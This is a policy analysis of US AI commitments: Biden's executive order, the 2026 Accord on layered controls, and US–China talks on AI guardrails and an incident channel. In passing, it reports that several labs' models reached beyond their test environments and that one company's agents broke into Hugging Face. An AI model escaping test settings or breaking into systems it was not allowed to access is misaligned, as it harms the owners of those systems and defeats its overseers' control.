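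The Biden administration was already preparing an executive order when it announced the White House commitments in July 2023, and Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October. Its reporting requirements relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The Commerce Department was to require reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a model powerful enough to threaten national security if misused. Until the department set its own threshold, this meant a model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, probably more than any developer had used by then. Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected the model's weights, and their red-teaming results. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those too.

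The order legally required part of the information sharing that the companies had promised in July, at least with the US government. It did not set a safety standard for models, so a company that reported alarming test results could still release the model.

Biden's executive order is the best American evidence for the first-step argument. Officials had announced it in advance, it came within four months of the companies' promises, and it covered several of the same subjects. But officials were already working on the order in July, so Biden might well have signed much the same one without those promises.

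In the same order, Biden took a different approach to other countries, instructing officials to encourage allies to support voluntary commitments similar to those of the American companies. He gave foreign governments no assurance that the reporting duties would last.

The reporting requirements in Biden's order lasted less than fifteen months, until Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule on quarterly reporting in September 2024 but had not finalized it. Because the order did not need a vote in Congress, Biden could issue it quickly and Trump could revoke it alone. No foreign government had grounds to object, because the companies owed their reports only to the US government.

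Supporters of the substitution argument can point to Congress's inaction on AI. In July 2023 the administration also promised to pursue bipartisan legislation. More than three years later, Congress was still considering the FRONTIER Act, a bill on risk management and outside evaluation, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring. The pledge and the order may have made a statute seem less urgent. But Congress also debated a general privacy law for years without passing one, so its failure to act on AI can be explained without the pledge or the order.

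### The 2026 Accord

The Trump administration began checking frontier models before it asked the companies for promises. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security + Technology, Khan (2026) dates a new executive order on advanced AI to 1 June 2026. Crowell & Moring says the order sets up a voluntary system for the government to examine models before their public release.

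The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that Trump has in practice created a licensing system, in which the government decides what standards new models must meet and when companies may release them. It objects that he did so without explicit authority from Congress and in near-total secrecy. If it is right, the US government already has considerable control over model releases, which other governments could easily underestimate because the system is called voluntary.

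On 29 September, Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the 2026 Accord. As Infosecurity Magazine reports, it came after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed that their models had reached beyond test environments. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking into systems
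- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and gets problems fixed
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls
- an independent committee of the board of directors that oversees the work and receives reports from the teams and auditors

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards. They wrote that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). They said they were committed to the controls whether or not anyone required them.

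Trump told reporters that the Accord was "morally binding" and that AI companies should police themselves. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that he also called it "almost like a constitution", and notes that nobody can legally enforce it. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms for Axios as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

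Trump signed the text himself, whereas Biden did not sign the White House commitments. A president can bind his country by a public declaration, but the four layers describe only what companies will do, and the final commitment is from "each of our companies". Trump's signature therefore adds prestige but does not commit the United States to anything.

The Accord is more specific than the 2023 text about who inside a company should be responsible for safety, and it gives outside auditors a permanent role. It is weaker in other respects. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it doesn't create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single method of testing. None of the four layers requires a company to publish its audits or show them to the government, whereas the 2023 commitments included public reporting.

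Senior figures from Amazon, Microsoft and Palantir attended the meeting but did not sign, although all three companies had made the White House commitments.

### Which argument the Accord supports

A proposal to Congress gives the substitution argument some support. According to a machine-written summary in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents (*White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*, 2026), the White House wants federal legislation that overrides state AI laws and creates no new regulators. If Congress agreed, companies could lose some legal duties while their voluntary promises stayed in place. But Trump has long opposed strict rules for AI and did not need the Accord as an excuse to refuse them. He may have obtained promises where the federal government would otherwise have done nothing.

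The Accord also did little to calm the demand for action. Two weeks later, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported on it alongside the launch of Team Human, a public movement for an international agreement to slow AI down. Crowell & Moring find that state legislators, congressional committees, regulators and private plaintiffs are all becoming more aggressive towards AI companies. In November the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, which probably makes it harder for the White House to pass a law on its own terms.

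The sentence about codification supports the first-step argument a little, since the companies accepted in writing that law could follow. But "may make sense" does not commit anyone to supporting a bill, whereas Biden's officials had at least said they were drafting an executive order.

American states had also legislated before the Accord. Crowell & Moring describe a wave of state laws on transparency and critical incident reports, and on safety audits in Illinois. They compare the Accord's external auditor to California's new process for validating AI auditors. According to Khan, OpenAI had proposed in June that federal law codify recent and pending state laws. In this case, the pledge's ideas may have come from law, or at least from bills. If so, a future federal law on audits would owe less to the Accord than its signatories could claim.

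The companies also have a practical reason to want a law. Plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development, and the law firm Crowell & Moring thinks regular meetings to set standards may raise similar concerns. A statute requiring every developer to hire an auditor would reduce the need for competitors to agree among themselves to do so.

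On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials, which has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Its report may help to decide between the two arguments. If the officials recommended a law based on the four layers, the Accord would begin to look like a first step. If they cited the Accord as a reason not to regulate the companies, that would be unusually direct evidence that it was a substitute for regulation.

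### Whether the Accord has gone abroad

As of early December 2026, there is no public evidence that Washington has offered the Accord to other governments as an American contribution. The signatories wrote of a positive future for "the American people and the world", but that phrase does not mention other governments. In 2023, by contrast, the White House named twenty governments it had consulted and three international projects it wanted the companies' commitments to support.

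Trump's other statements make such an offer look less likely. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that he had rejected those calls and announced the Accord as a way to address concerns about the technology. He told Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. American officials could still have recommended the Accord to others in private.

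The next obvious occasion is the G20 summit, which Trump will host in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Secretary of State Marco Rubio expects 34 countries to attend, according to *US does not invite IMF, World Bank heads to G20 summit* (2026). The American presidency has cut the G20's working groups to four, one of them on innovation. According to NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda*, the priorities for AI are adoption, worker training and preventing differing national rules from holding back business, rather than safety guardrails. The Accord, a voluntary text that American companies have already signed, would suit that agenda, but the article does not mention it among the preparations.

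### What Washington and Beijing have promised each other

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, during the APEC summit. Both governments reported that the leaders had affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political commitment by two states about their own conduct. It was newer for China, because the United States had already announced a similar policy for its own arsenal in 2022.

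The leaders did not define human control or arrange any checks. An army could leave the launch order to a person but let AI produce the warning that persuades them to give it.

Next, after a three-day summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China said they would set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would also meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

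The White House also said that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Two months later, Chinese accounts still described Xi as speaking of "AI".

An agreement to set up a channel is easier to check than a promise to be careful, because it is clear whether officials can use the channel. VOA (2026), citing Reuters, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng had discussed an emergency mechanism in September, but that it was not yet operational by mid-November. Warnings still depended largely on direct contact between senior officials. Bessent said the two sides would use the APEC talks to work out how to warn each other of safety problems and share methods of testing advanced systems.

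### Five accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The American side has made the clearest claims about what they agreed on AI.

Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He added that they "didn't get into the definition". The next day in Washington he went further, saying they were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that nobody has announced what the guardrails would contain, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

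Bessent gave a more definite account to CNBC that same day. He said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same interview he limited this to major military actions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Using a drone that picks its own target in a small skirmish would break the wider promise but perhaps not the narrower one. Either version covers more than the decision to use nuclear weapons, which Biden and Xi discussed in Lima.

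The Chinese accounts are vaguer. Global Times (2026), relying on the state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi called on both countries to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The report mentions neither guardrails nor military decisions. In the foreign ministry's version of the meeting, Trump also asked the countries to cooperate on super intelligence. But the ministry named no specific safety arrangement that he and Xi had agreed on, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

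These accounts are compatible. Governments usually publish what their own leader said, and Beijing may have seen no need to announce an agreement without a text. But Xi's call for cooperation is weaker than an agreement to adopt rules, and the Chinese accounts do not confirm Bessent's version. The White House had not released its own readout when CNA published its analysis, so the American version came from interviews and press remarks.

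Trump's statement about joint guardrails has some features of a binding declaration, since a head of state made it in public about what his own government would do. But it is far too vague to create a legal duty, and by his own account the leaders had not defined the minimum. Bessent was reporting what two other people had agreed, and a treasury secretary does not obviously have authority to bind the United States on military matters.

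Trump attacked global rules and welcomed joint guardrails within two days. He also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate AI regulations for safety, according to CNA, which cites Reuters. The most likely explanation is that he objects to strict rules or rules made by many governments, but not to a loose understanding with China, the only country he regards as a serious competitor.

Trump, Xi and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, made no promises about AI in the most formal text of the day, a joint declaration that nuclear war must never be fought. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, identifies four subjects in the declaration: United Nations reform, fuel supplies, the immunity of officials from international courts, and nuclear war. The Korea Times (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*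 that the leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but gave no date. They could have used the declaration to repeat the Lima wording on human control and bring Russia into that commitment.

Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in Miami. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists disputes over AI chips and export controls among the obstacles. Guo Shan of Hutong Research told CNA that talks on AI safety had probably become less likely since a scandal over Nvidia chips, because China could not tell whom to talk to in a divided administration.

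### Armed forces and AI developers

In these cases the two states make promises about their own armed forces and contact between officials, and leave promises about building models to companies. The simplest explanation is that governments have more direct control over their armed forces than over companies. A president can order generals to keep a person in charge of a weapon, but needs a law, some other form of pressure or a company's agreement to change how that company trains its models. Each state also has more to fear from the other's weapons than from its chatbots, so it has a reason to offer restraint in exchange for the other's. American diplomacy with other countries partly follows the same pattern. In 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which more than fifty states endorsed.

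But two rival nuclear powers would probably discuss weapons at any summit, so their meetings make the pattern look stronger than it is. Some agreements among other states are exceptions to it.

The most important promise states have made themselves is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature on 5 September 2024. The United States, Britain and the European Union all signed that day. States that join must address the risks that private companies' AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but the treaty does not cover national defence. Washington and Beijing have done almost the reverse. Each state may choose how to deal with private companies, however, and the treaty sets no tests for frontier models. Signing alone does not make a country a party.

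The San Francisco Declaration of November 2026 is another exception. According to VOA, the United States and nine partners, including Britain, Japan and India, promised to work together to protect AI supply chains and to stop the theft or smuggling of sensitive technology. Here governments made promises in their own names about commerce rather than their armed forces, but they said nothing about how a company should test a model.

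States regulate how companies build models much more than their promises to each other suggest. The EU's AI Act regulates model developers with legal force, but it is not a promise to other states. The same is true of China's domestic rules and of whatever control Washington now exercises over releases.

Governments would run the US–China incident channel, but it would depend partly on companies, because many of the incidents would begin inside them. Suppose an American company's agents broke into a Chinese platform, as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face in July. Washington could warn Beijing only if it knew about the break-in. Some American states require developers to report critical incidents, but under the Accord a company's teams and auditors report to its own board. The American government has therefore agreed to set up the channel without a promise in the Accord that companies will tell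 it about incidents.
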